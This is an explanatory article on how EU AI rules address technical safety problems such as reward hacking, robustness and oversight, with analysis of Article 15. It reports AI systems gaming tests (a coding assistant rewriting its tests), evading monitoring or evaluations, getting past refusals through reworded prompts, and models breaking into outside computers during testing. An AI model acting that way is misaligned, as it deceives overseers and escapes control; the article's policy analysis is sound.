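# How AI regulation covers technical AI safety problems

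## The technical safety problems and the rules compared with them

AI regulation consists of the laws, codes and technical standards that place duties on people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Technical AI safety is a field of machine-learning research that studies why AI systems behave in ways their makers did not intend and how to prevent it. Researchers mostly classify failures by what went wrong in a system or its training, while legislators mostly classify them by who might be hurt and where, such as a job applicant, a patient or the customers of a power grid. A law can therefore place many duties on the maker of a hiring tool without addressing the mechanism that makes the tool pick the wrong people, and it takes some work to find out whether a given law addresses it.

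### Where the lists of problems come from

The best-known list of technical safety problems comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Much of the public discussion of AI accidents then concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, which the six researchers thought needlessly speculative. Their paper instead uses the example of an office-cleaning robot and sorts what could go wrong by cause. The designer may write down the wrong objective, meaning the numerical score that training pushes a system to raise. This can lead to negative side effects and reward hacking. The designer may also be able to judge the robot's work correctly but unable to do so often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Or the objective may be right, but the robot still acts badly because its training data were poor or its surroundings changed. The problems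 here are safe exploration (trying out new actions without doing damage) and robustness to a change of surroundings.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list after large language models had arrived, with the headings robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds this list wider in scope than the earlier one because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. Monitoring concerns what people can find out about a finished system, including abilities its designers did not know it had. Systemic safety concerns a system's surroundings, such as the security of the computers it runs on.

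In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also warned against leaving safety to regulators. They argued that robust safety rules usually arrive after a catastrophe, and that competition pushes both companies and authorities to take shortcuts. Their example was Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. The EU AI Act is at least a partial exception, because it was adopted in 2024 without a comparable AI disaster happening first.

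Neither list is official, and the boundaries between problems have changed. The seven problems below draw on both papers, and their definitions follow current usage.

### Seven technical problems

*Goal misspecification* means that the objective developers train a system on differs from what they want. For example, a recommender trained to maximise clicks will pursue them even where this makes users compulsive and unhappy. Writing a better objective is hard. A cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there are too many other breakable things to list. A more general approach is to penalise any change to the room, by subtracting from the reward the distance *d*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>) between its present state and its starting state. But as Amodei and colleagues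 point out, this gives the robot a reason to resist all other changes too, including those made by people in the room. Finer versions compare the room with how it would have been had the robot stayed passive, but "passive" is hard to define when, for example, the robot is holding something heavy.

*Reward hacking* means that a system scores well on its training or test objective without doing the intended task. In a boat-racing game that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, an AI player earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Reward hacking overlaps with goal misspecification, which is the gap in the objective that the behaviour exploits. Developers now often use a second neural network to assign the reward. Training then pushes the first network towards outputs that the second wrongly scores highly, much as an outside attacker would search for inputs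 that fool it.

*Goal misgeneralisation* means that a system trained on a correct objective learns a different goal, and the difference shows only in new situations. A digital assistant might know how to book flights with a credit card but still choose the wrong destination. Inspectors will find this problem hard to detect because the written objective is correct and the system performs well on familiar cases. *Misalignment* means behaviour that departs from what developers or users intend, whatever the cause.

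*Robustness* means keeping acceptable performance when inputs or conditions change. Some changes happen by chance. In distribution shift, the data a system meets in use differ from its training data, as when the cleaning robot takes habits it learned in an office onto a factory floor. Other changes are attacks, as when a criminal rewrites a piece of malware until the detector lets it through. Attackers can also plant bad examples in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition lock that works normally except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. They also complained that research on attacks had concentrated on imperceptible changes to an input, although malware does not have to look almost identical to a harmless program. A system that passes a test against one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to others.

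*Human oversight* means people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop a system in use. A forecaster whose model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain can use that figure well only if it rains on about 70 per cent of such days. If the model is overconfident, she will defer to it when she should overrule it. A stop button is therefore only part of oversight, but it raises a research problem of its own. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which sets out simple test environments for AI agents, calls this problem "safe interruptibility", meaning that people should be able to interrupt an agent and override its actions at any time.

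*Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot readily check. The cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and put stray phones aside, but people in the office don't want to be asked about every object it finds. In 2016 the main obstacle was the time and effort of answering such questions. Hendrycks and colleagues added that people cannot verify some statements in any reasonable time, a problem that grows as systems take on longer and more expert work.

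The *validity of safety tests* is how well their results predict a system's behavior outside the test. Volkswagen sold cars designed to get past emissions monitors, and an AI system could come to do something similar without anyone planning it. In one experiment, simple digital organisms evolved to detect monitoring and "play dead" until it ended. Tests can also miss abilities. After one image-generating model was released, users discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures markedly better. This example concerns *capability*, what a model is able to do, while the digital organisms concern *propensity*, what a system tends to do. Testing one provides little information about the other.

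### How the rules bind

According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, governments have mostly responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. But the EU uses four kinds of text, which bind in different ways.

- A statute is law. The AI Act is one, and so are the American state laws on developers' safety policies. An authority can punish a company that breaks it.
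- A voluntary code binds only through a company's decision to sign. The main example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.
- A technical standard is an engineering document from a standards body. Following it is optional, but once the EU officially references a *harmonised standard*, a company that follows it gains a presumption of compliance: authorities start from the assumption that the company has met the legal requirements that the standard covers.
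- A voluntary accord is a public pledge with no legal penalty behind it. The AI Pact, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes, invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations.

A statute typically states an aim in general terms, and a standard or code supplies the method. The coverage of a technical problem therefore often depends on a document that is still unfinished.

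### The two tracks of the AI Act

The AI Act applies to AI that companies offer in the EU, wherever they are based, and it approaches risky AI from two directions.

One track covers *high-risk AI systems*, which the Act classifies by use in two lists. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III covers sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. CV-sorting software is high-risk even if it uses the same technique as a spam filter, which is not high-risk. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, have most of the duties. These include continuous risk management, human oversight (Article 14), and robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

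The other track covers *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* and is based on capability. According to the National Law Review, the Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact. Providers must evaluate these models, test them adversarially (by trying to make them fail), protect them against intruders and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and "loss of control" among the risks that providers must address. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

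The division matters because each technical problem can fall under either track or neither. The rules expressly require the CV sorter to be robust, and they expressly include loss of control as a concern for the most powerful models. But a coding assistant that cheats on its tests by rewriting them, a clear case of reward hacking, may fall under neither track. It performs no listed high-risk use, and if its underlying model is below the computing threshold, the systemic-risk duties apply only if the Commission designates that model.

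The tracks also have different timetables. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. Most of the dates below come from that regulation and from the amended text of the Act in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The date for older general-purpose models comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

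| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
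| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products in Annex I |

Since August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The postponement does not affect these powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendment was still under negotiation.

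The EU said it delayed the duties for high-risk systems because the standards were late, as were the national authorities that would apply them. Even after the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date stays outside the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same amendment removed machinery from the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. An industrial version of the cleaning robot in the 2016 example would probably fall under that arrangement.

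### The legal status of the Code of Practice

The Act sets out its duties for the most powerful models only briefly, and the Code of Practice gives most of the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signatories to the Code's Safety and Security chapter commit to a process for finding, analysing and limiting systemic risks, and to proceeding only if they judge the risks acceptable.

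The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that signing and following the Code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that do not sign must show compliance in another way. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic were among the first to sign, and Meta declined (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

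However, the Code is weaker than a harmonised standard. According to the recitals to the 2026 amendment (the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law), codes of practice have a "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. For this reason, the European Union removed the Commission's power to approve codes by formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Fines are for breaches of the Act's own obligations, so departing from the Code matters legally as evidence that a provider has failed to meet them.

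The Code probably contains the most detailed treatment of misalignment in EU rules, but no company has to sign it. The statutory duties it is based on still apply to companies that don't sign, including Meta.

### Five questions about coverage

*Coverage* means how far a rule deals with a technical problem. A single yes or no hides too much, so it helps to break the matter into five questions:

1. Does the rule name the problem, or describe it clearly enough to identify it?
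2. Must someone assess it?
3. Must someone reduce it?
4. Is there a test with a pass mark?
5. Can an authority enforce the rule?

These questions can have different answers. For example, an authority may have full power to fine a company over a missing document even though no rule requires the company to make its system safer.

One example is the new ban on AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent. Suppose a company's general image generator refuses requests for these images, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. In technical terms, this is a failure of robustness to attack.

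The text describes the problem well enough. The article on unintended generation requires providers to take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account, and its recital mentions circumvention. The text is less clear about assessment. The article contains no separate duty to run tests, but it applies a standard based on whether the forbidden output is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, which a provider could hardly determine without testing. The requirements for reducing the problem are firm. Where the outcome is foreseeable, the generator may go on the market only with reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

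Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The recital gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so a company whose filter stops 99 attempts in 100 cannot tell from the text whether it has complied. Enforcement is strong, but it only starts on 2 December 2026. From then on, the AI Office will police generators whose provider also made the underlying model, and national authorities will police most others. Fines for prohibited practices run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

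That is a good result by the standards of AI law, and it came about because the harm is specific and anyone can recognise it in the output. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to write rules for because it has no comparably specific and recognisable harm.

### How a law can name a problem and impose no duty

Laws can mention a problem without creating an obligation to address it. Readers most often make the mistake of treating recitals as obligations. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals do not bind on their own, although authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 37 of the 2026 amendment names "unpredictable model behaviour", poor robustness and vulnerability to attack among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, but it does not itself require developers to prevent unpredictable behaviour. An authority that wants to act on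 such behaviour needs an article that requires something of the provider, and the wording of that article determines whether the provider has breached it.

An article may also name a problem and permit a remedy without requiring developers to act. The amended Act allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The same article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in most AI outside the high-risk category.

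Other articles require action without requiring a particular result. For example, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 the text has specified that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. An authority could object if a company took no measures, but it would struggle to object if the measures were useless.

Scope and timing can also weaken a duty. High-risk systems must be robust, but under the 2026 amendment, AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The robustness article has been law since 2024, but the high-risk requirements don't apply to CV sorters until December 2027, so a sorter that fails on unfamiliar CVs before then doesn't violate them.

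Drafters stop short partly because the research is incomplete, though lobbying and haste sometimes play a role too. A legislator can require a car to stop within a set distance because engineers know how to measure stopping distance and how to build brakes. For several of the seven problems, researchers don't yet know how to measure the problem or how to solve it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that regulators can set higher and more practicable standards once the research community has solutions for them to prescribe.

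## Four views on how well the rules cover the problems

People who work on AI regulation disagree about how well the rules cover technical problems. One group thinks the rules already impose the right duties and only lack enforcement. A second doubts that anyone can test for what the rules demand. A third doubts that the rules apply to a model before its release. A fourth thinks the law should not prescribe technical methods at all. One person can hold more than one of these views.

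Most of the recent argument is about the duties the EU places on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, around the time the public learned that models being tested had broken into outside organisations' computers.

### The rules suffice and enforcement is lacking

The European Commission is the most prominent holder of this view. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission added that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until retirement.

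The best argument for this view is that broad duties can cover problems the law does not list. A provider that must assess loss of control has to consider whatever could cause it, including reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, even if no article names them. Broad duties also stay relevant when the technology changes. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, made a similar claim about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. She said that the Act covers them "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). The AI Office was still assessing the new risks from agents at the time, so her claim was more about legal scope than safety.

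"Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules," Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). So far, enforcement has meant requests for information. In November she told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, including how many incidents there had been and which occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

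Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist, including those to restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. But he told Tech Policy Press that the Commission must give the Office "political backing, resources, and technical expertise" to act immediately. He also wants clearer rules to discourage irresponsible companies, which goes a little further than asking for better enforcement.

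The staffing figures support Benifei on resources, since the Office has few people to check the work of some of the world's richest technology companies. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, counts 40 people working on AI safety across the whole Office.

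Other supporters of the Act think the Commission has been too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had signed a letter on enforcement, wanted the message "use the powers, actively and early" on record before the first decisions. She told Tech Policy Press, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

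More staff and bolder decisions would help if companies are ignoring duties they know how to meet, but much less if neither the companies nor the AI Office can tell whether a model is safe.

### The duties run ahead of the science

Virkkunen has conceded part of this view, saying that models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult and took expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. For this reason the European Commission sent companies guidance on external evaluation along with its questions. In October it also convened its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor the newest models, according to its *AI scientific panel* page.

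In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) surveyed the technical tools that regulators would need and found many of them unfinished or untried. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools. Yet Reuel and colleagues found a "lack of technical clarity" on how to do such evaluations comprehensively and reliably, and no evaluations existed for some risks.

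Part of the difficulty is logical, because tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A model that deceives its users in a test clearly can deceive them, but one that doesn't may still have the ability, because the evaluator may not have found the request that brings it out.

Evaluators also cannot test every possible request. Language models read text in pieces called tokens. GPT-2, an early model, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows about 50,000²⁰, or 10⁹⁴, different strings of just 20 tokens. By one estimate, the observable universe contains 10⁸⁰ particles. So a provider could pass every available test and still be unable to show that its model is safe.

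Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether any given rule is desirable. Bill Marino, a computer science researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues more pointedly that parts of the AI Act require companies to solve an "open problem", meaning one that researchers have not solved, at least without serious trade-offs. He wrote this in a blog post for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence shortly before the Act took effect.

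One of his examples is the duty to design high-risk systems so that people can "correctly interpret" their outputs. Researchers had not agreed on what it means to explain an AI system's output or how to judge an explanation, and the existing tools did not work on large language models. Another is the duty to make systems resilient to attack. Researchers had tried for a decade, without success, to protect models from inputs designed to fool them. Marino also describes a "closed-box conundrum". A company that builds a high-risk product on another firm's model must ensure that the product complies, but it often can't inspect the model or its training data.

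The objection to Marino is that the Act often demands less than perfection. He notes himself that it asks for "appropriate" levels of accuracy, which an authority could interpret according to what is feasible. But it falls largely to the bodies that write technical standards to decide what is appropriate, and Marino asks them not to set requirements that even the best researchers cannot foresee how to meet. The standards are late, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates for high-risk duties are fixed regardless of when the standards are published. Companies could therefore face duties in December 2027 without an agreed method for meeting them.

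Even if this diagnosis is right, it could be used to argue for different policies, such as softer duties, public money for research, or keeping models off the market until adequate tests exist. A duty that requires more than the science can yet deliver may also help, because it gives companies a reason to fund the research.

### The rules were built for finished products

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the AI Act "product legislation". Its main concepts include "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which suit products like toasters and medical scanners because these seldom harm outsiders before they go on sale. An AI model connected to the internet, however, can do damage while its developers are still testing it. Gori told Tech Policy Press that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to such a model.

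Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, is more definite. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the Act's drafters never envisaged agents that escape during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

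The Commission's statement covers the entire lifecycle, but an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. The two statements are compatible if the duties apply during testing but the Commission acts on them only after an escape. The Commission would then enforce a developer's duty to prevent escapes too late to prevent the one that prompted it to act.

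Remedies are another difficulty. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin considers market restriction one of the strongest tools in the Act. But he told Soares that a provider can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down one model and moved on to another. He thinks regulators should specify which safeguards they could demand, such as limits on internet access until a provider has solved its safety problems. He also suggests checking whether companies keep the commitments they made in the Code of Practice.

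Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told the same publication that "current safeguards against AI threats are entirely inadequate." He was criticizing safeguards in general, so his comment doesn't specifically support the argument about product law.

Autonomy also makes AI harder to regulate as a product. Product rules work best when the maker can foresee how people will use the product, and the AI Act classifies high-risk systems by use. Reuel and colleagues note that users can adapt an agent with their own instructions and new tools, which makes its uses and risks particularly hard to foresee. The same agent might sort both holiday photographs and job applications. This is less of a problem for the Act's rules for the most capable models, because they depend on capability, but the dispute about testing concerns those rules too.

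### The law should require disclosure or punish harm

Supporters of this view would require developers to publish their safety practices or pay for the damage they cause, and would let them make most technical choices themselves.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a moderate version of the case for disclosure. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the working group that wrote it, at the request of California's governor. The group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, because they know far more about their models than outsiders do. It also recommended protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Its motto was "trust but verify", and it favoured third-party evaluation as well as disclosure by developers.

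Anthropic made a related proposal in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and make it illegal to lie about whether they followed it. Anthropic argued against writing rigid technical standards into law because evaluation methods can become outdated within months. The argument is serious, although Anthropic would itself be bound by those standards. California adopted a disclosure law, SB 53, later that year.

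The American federal government has resisted regulation more broadly. Virkkunen acknowledged that Washington opposes international rules because it says they would hinder innovation, and President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk. These objections support fewer rules of any kind and do not by themselves favour disclosure over technical duties.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, also appeals to people who doubt the tests. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to find whatever method prevents it, so the regulator does not have to choose one. This applies even to damage from problems that no legislator has named. In the EU, Voss has complained that the Commission neglected AI liability, and other members of the Parliament have proposed adding it to the Act. Voss also wants stronger enforcement of the existing duties, so he would not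 replace them with liability.

Liability works only if a court can establish who is responsible. Gori noted that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. If an AI system escaped, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the company did not want the escape, or whether to examine what the company did to prevent it. When several agents act together, it may also be hard to trace the damage to one of them. The worst accidents could also cost more than any company can pay.

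Disclosure has a different weakness, because outsiders may be unable to check what a company publishes. In November 2026 several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations in the existing rules rest on providers' own declarations. According to the summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, for example about computing use and evaluation results. Companies also can't disclose what they haven't noticed, and Virkkunen has said that they sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

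### The disputed points

**Does naming a risk create a duty to measure it?** The Commission treats the duty to assess loss of control as substantial. Sceptics would reply that a provider can "assess" a risk by writing several pages of argument, without measuring how often its model evades controls. The AI Office's decisions could largely settle this. If it rejects assessments that contain no measurements and makes providers run the missing tests, the sceptics' objection should lose some force. If it accepts them, the Commission's claim to have everything in place will look much weaker.

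**Do valid tests exist?** Reuel and colleagues suggest building a small model with a known flaw and seeing whether a test detects it. Repeated successes would weaken the claim that the rules require tests that researchers cannot yet provide, but would not refute it, because some properties may appear only in the most capable models. Comparing evaluations made before release with what the same models did afterwards would provide stronger evidence. If models often pass a test and then do what it was supposed to rule out, hiring more inspectors to demand the same test will not help much.

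**Which stages of a model's life do the rules reach?** This is mainly a question of legal interpretation, so a decision could settle it more cleanly than the other disputes. If the Commission fined a developer over an escape during testing and the EU's courts upheld the fine, Scannell's reading would be hard to defend. If the courts annulled the fine because the model was not yet on the market, those who say the rules suffice would need the law to be amended. By November 2026, the Commission's enquiries had got no further than written questions. Even a ruling upholding the fine would leave Pandit's question open, because a fine after one escape doesn't necessarily prevent the next.

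**Is it enough to publish a plan and follow it?** The Code of Practice commits OpenAI and Anthropic to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable, but their models still got out. This is weak evidence against relying on plans, since nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them. Independent audits would provide better evidence. If auditors found that companies followed their published plans and that serious incidents became rarer, supporters of disclosure would have a good case for letting developers choose their own methods. If incidents continued even though companies followed their plans, the plans would be at fault, and a law that required only publication could not fix them.

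## Robustness and resistance to attack

Of the seven technical problems, robustness seems the most likely to be covered well by the AI Act. Article 15 has the word in its title, requires robustness of every high-risk system, and lists several kinds of attack by the names researchers use. The 2026 amendment delayed these duties until at least December 2027 but did not change the article's opening paragraph (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*, current text).

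In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compared the Act's wording with machine-learning research. They interpreted robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against anything that disrupts a system's performance. But they found important terms and distinctions unclear or inconsistent with the research, including "appropriate level", "consistently" and the distinction between robustness and cybersecurity. A provider has to interpret each of these before it can follow the article, and its interpretation can determine whether a weak system passes.

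### How researchers define robustness

Researchers start from a *loss*, a number for how wrong an answer is. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the simplest loss *L* is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer and P the distribution, or mix of cases, that supplies the test data. Ordinary performance is the average loss on that mix:

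*R*<sub>P</sub>(*f*) = E<sub>(x,y)~P</sub> [ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ]

E stands for the average. With this simple loss the result is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

*Robustness to distribution shift* concerns the same average on a different mix of cases, Q:

*R*<sub>Q</sub>(*f*) = E<sub>(x,y)~Q</sub> [ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ]

A classifier is robust to the change from P to Q if this loss stays acceptably low. Nobody can test every possible Q, so a claim of robustness means little unless the developer specifies which changes it covers.

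*Adversarial robustness* concerns the worst case. Let Δ be the set of changes that an attacker may make to an input without changing the correct answer:

*R*<sub>adv</sub>(*f*) = E<sub>(x,y)~P</sub> [ max<sub>δ∈Δ</sub> *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

For each input, the attacker picks the permitted change δ that produces the highest loss, and the formula averages these losses. Leaving the input unchanged is normally permitted, so the loss under attack can't be lower than the ordinary loss. Testers can rarely try every change in Δ, so they search for damaging ones. A better search may find failures they missed, so measured accuracy under attack is usually too high.

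### A CV sorter tested three ways

Suppose a company sells software that decides which job applicants are suitable for interview, and has set its own minimum accuracy of 90 per cent. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Test on 1,000 CVs | Sorted correctly | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| CVs like those in the training data | 920 | 0.08 |
| CVs from a country where the employer has not recruited before | 780 | 0.22 |
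| CVs like those in the training data, which applicants may reword without changing the facts | 410 | 0.59 |

In the last test, a CV counts as correct only if the sorter is right about every version the testers try. The result depends heavily on which changes the testers allow. If applicants could change only the layout, the sorter might get 880 CVs right.

An average can hide the second result. If one applicant in ten comes from the new country, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 78, or 90.6 per cent, which is still a pass.

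Fixing the third result may also reduce accuracy on ordinary CVs. Suppose the developers retrain the sorter on reworded CVs, and it now gets 630 right under attack but only 870 right on ordinary CVs. It is much harder to fool, but it now fails the company's own test. Researchers have often seen this trade-off, although its size varies with the task and the method.

### Accuracy and consistent performance

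Paragraph 1 of the EU AI Act's *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Paragraph 3 requires providers to state the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

The company can truthfully print the 92 per cent result in the instructions. Article 13, which covers the instructions as a whole, also requires providers to describe the robustness and cybersecurity for which they have tested a system, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A company that knows about the foreign CVs should therefore mention them, but one that never ran the second test has less to disclose.

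"Appropriate" can mean good enough for the use, or as good as current technology allows. If no available method gets a CV sorter above 63 per cent under attack, the first meaning might keep such sorters off the market, while the second would allow them. Under Article 8, providers must consider both a system's purpose and the state of the art, but it is unclear which takes priority.

"Consistently" has a similar problem. It could mean consistently over time, so that a sorter with 92 per cent accuracy at launch should still have about 92 per cent two years later. It could also mean consistently across conditions, in which case a fall to 78 per cent on foreign CVs would look like a breach. The first reading is probably more natural, because the article says "throughout their lifecycle" and because researchers already use "robustness" to mean consistent performance under changed conditions, so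 the second reading would make the article repeat itself. But the two are hard to separate in practice, since the mix of applicants changes over the years.

Paragraph 2 doesn't provide a number either. It requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, but don't set levels for those that are. More guidelines were to follow to help companies comply, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Article 9, on risk management, does require providers to test against thresholds, but they set these themselves beforehand, as the company did with its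 90 per cent.

### Errors, faults and changed conditions

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It suggests technical redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans. These terms come from conventional engineering, which deals with faults such as broken sensors and corrupted files. A second copy of the CV sorter on another server helps when the first server crashes, but it doesn't help the foreign applicants, because both copies make the same mistakes.

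The nearest counterpart in machine learning is robustness to distribution shift, a term the article doesn't use. Whether the 78 per cent result counts under paragraph 4 therefore depends on whether an unfamiliar but sound CV is an "inconsistency" in the environment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* also lists "unexpected situations", which fits better. But a recital is only a guide to interpretation, and an employer starting to recruit abroad is hardly unexpected.

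The recital's version of a fail-safe plan is more useful for this problem. It describes mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies. For a classifier, this means declining to answer. Suppose the sorter refers 200 of the 1,000 foreign CVs to a recruiter, including 150 of the 220 it would have misclassified. It then decides the other 800 with 70 errors, an accuracy of about 91 per cent. That is enough for the company to pass, provided that the sorter can detect unfamiliar CVs and the recruiter has time to read 200 of them properly.

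"As resilient as possible" also looks stricter than the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1. If the company could raise 78 per cent to 85 by buying more training data, paragraph 4 seems to require the purchase even if 78 would have been appropriate. Taken literally, it would require every feasible improvement at any price. An authority is unlikely to insist on that, but until there are decisions or standards, it is unclear how much improvement one would require.

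### Feedback loops

The same paragraph has a rule for systems that keep learning once they are on the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* illustrates this with a hiring assistant that is biased against one demographic group. If the developer retrains the assistant on its own output, the bias can grow.

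To use invented numbers again, suppose that half of the applicants in each of two groups are suitable, but the sorter shortlists 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. If it then learns from its own decisions as though they were correct, 40 per cent becomes the target rate for the second group, and any further errors move the rate from 40 per cent rather than from 50. The sorter's loss on its own records stays low throughout, because those records count its past decisions as correct.

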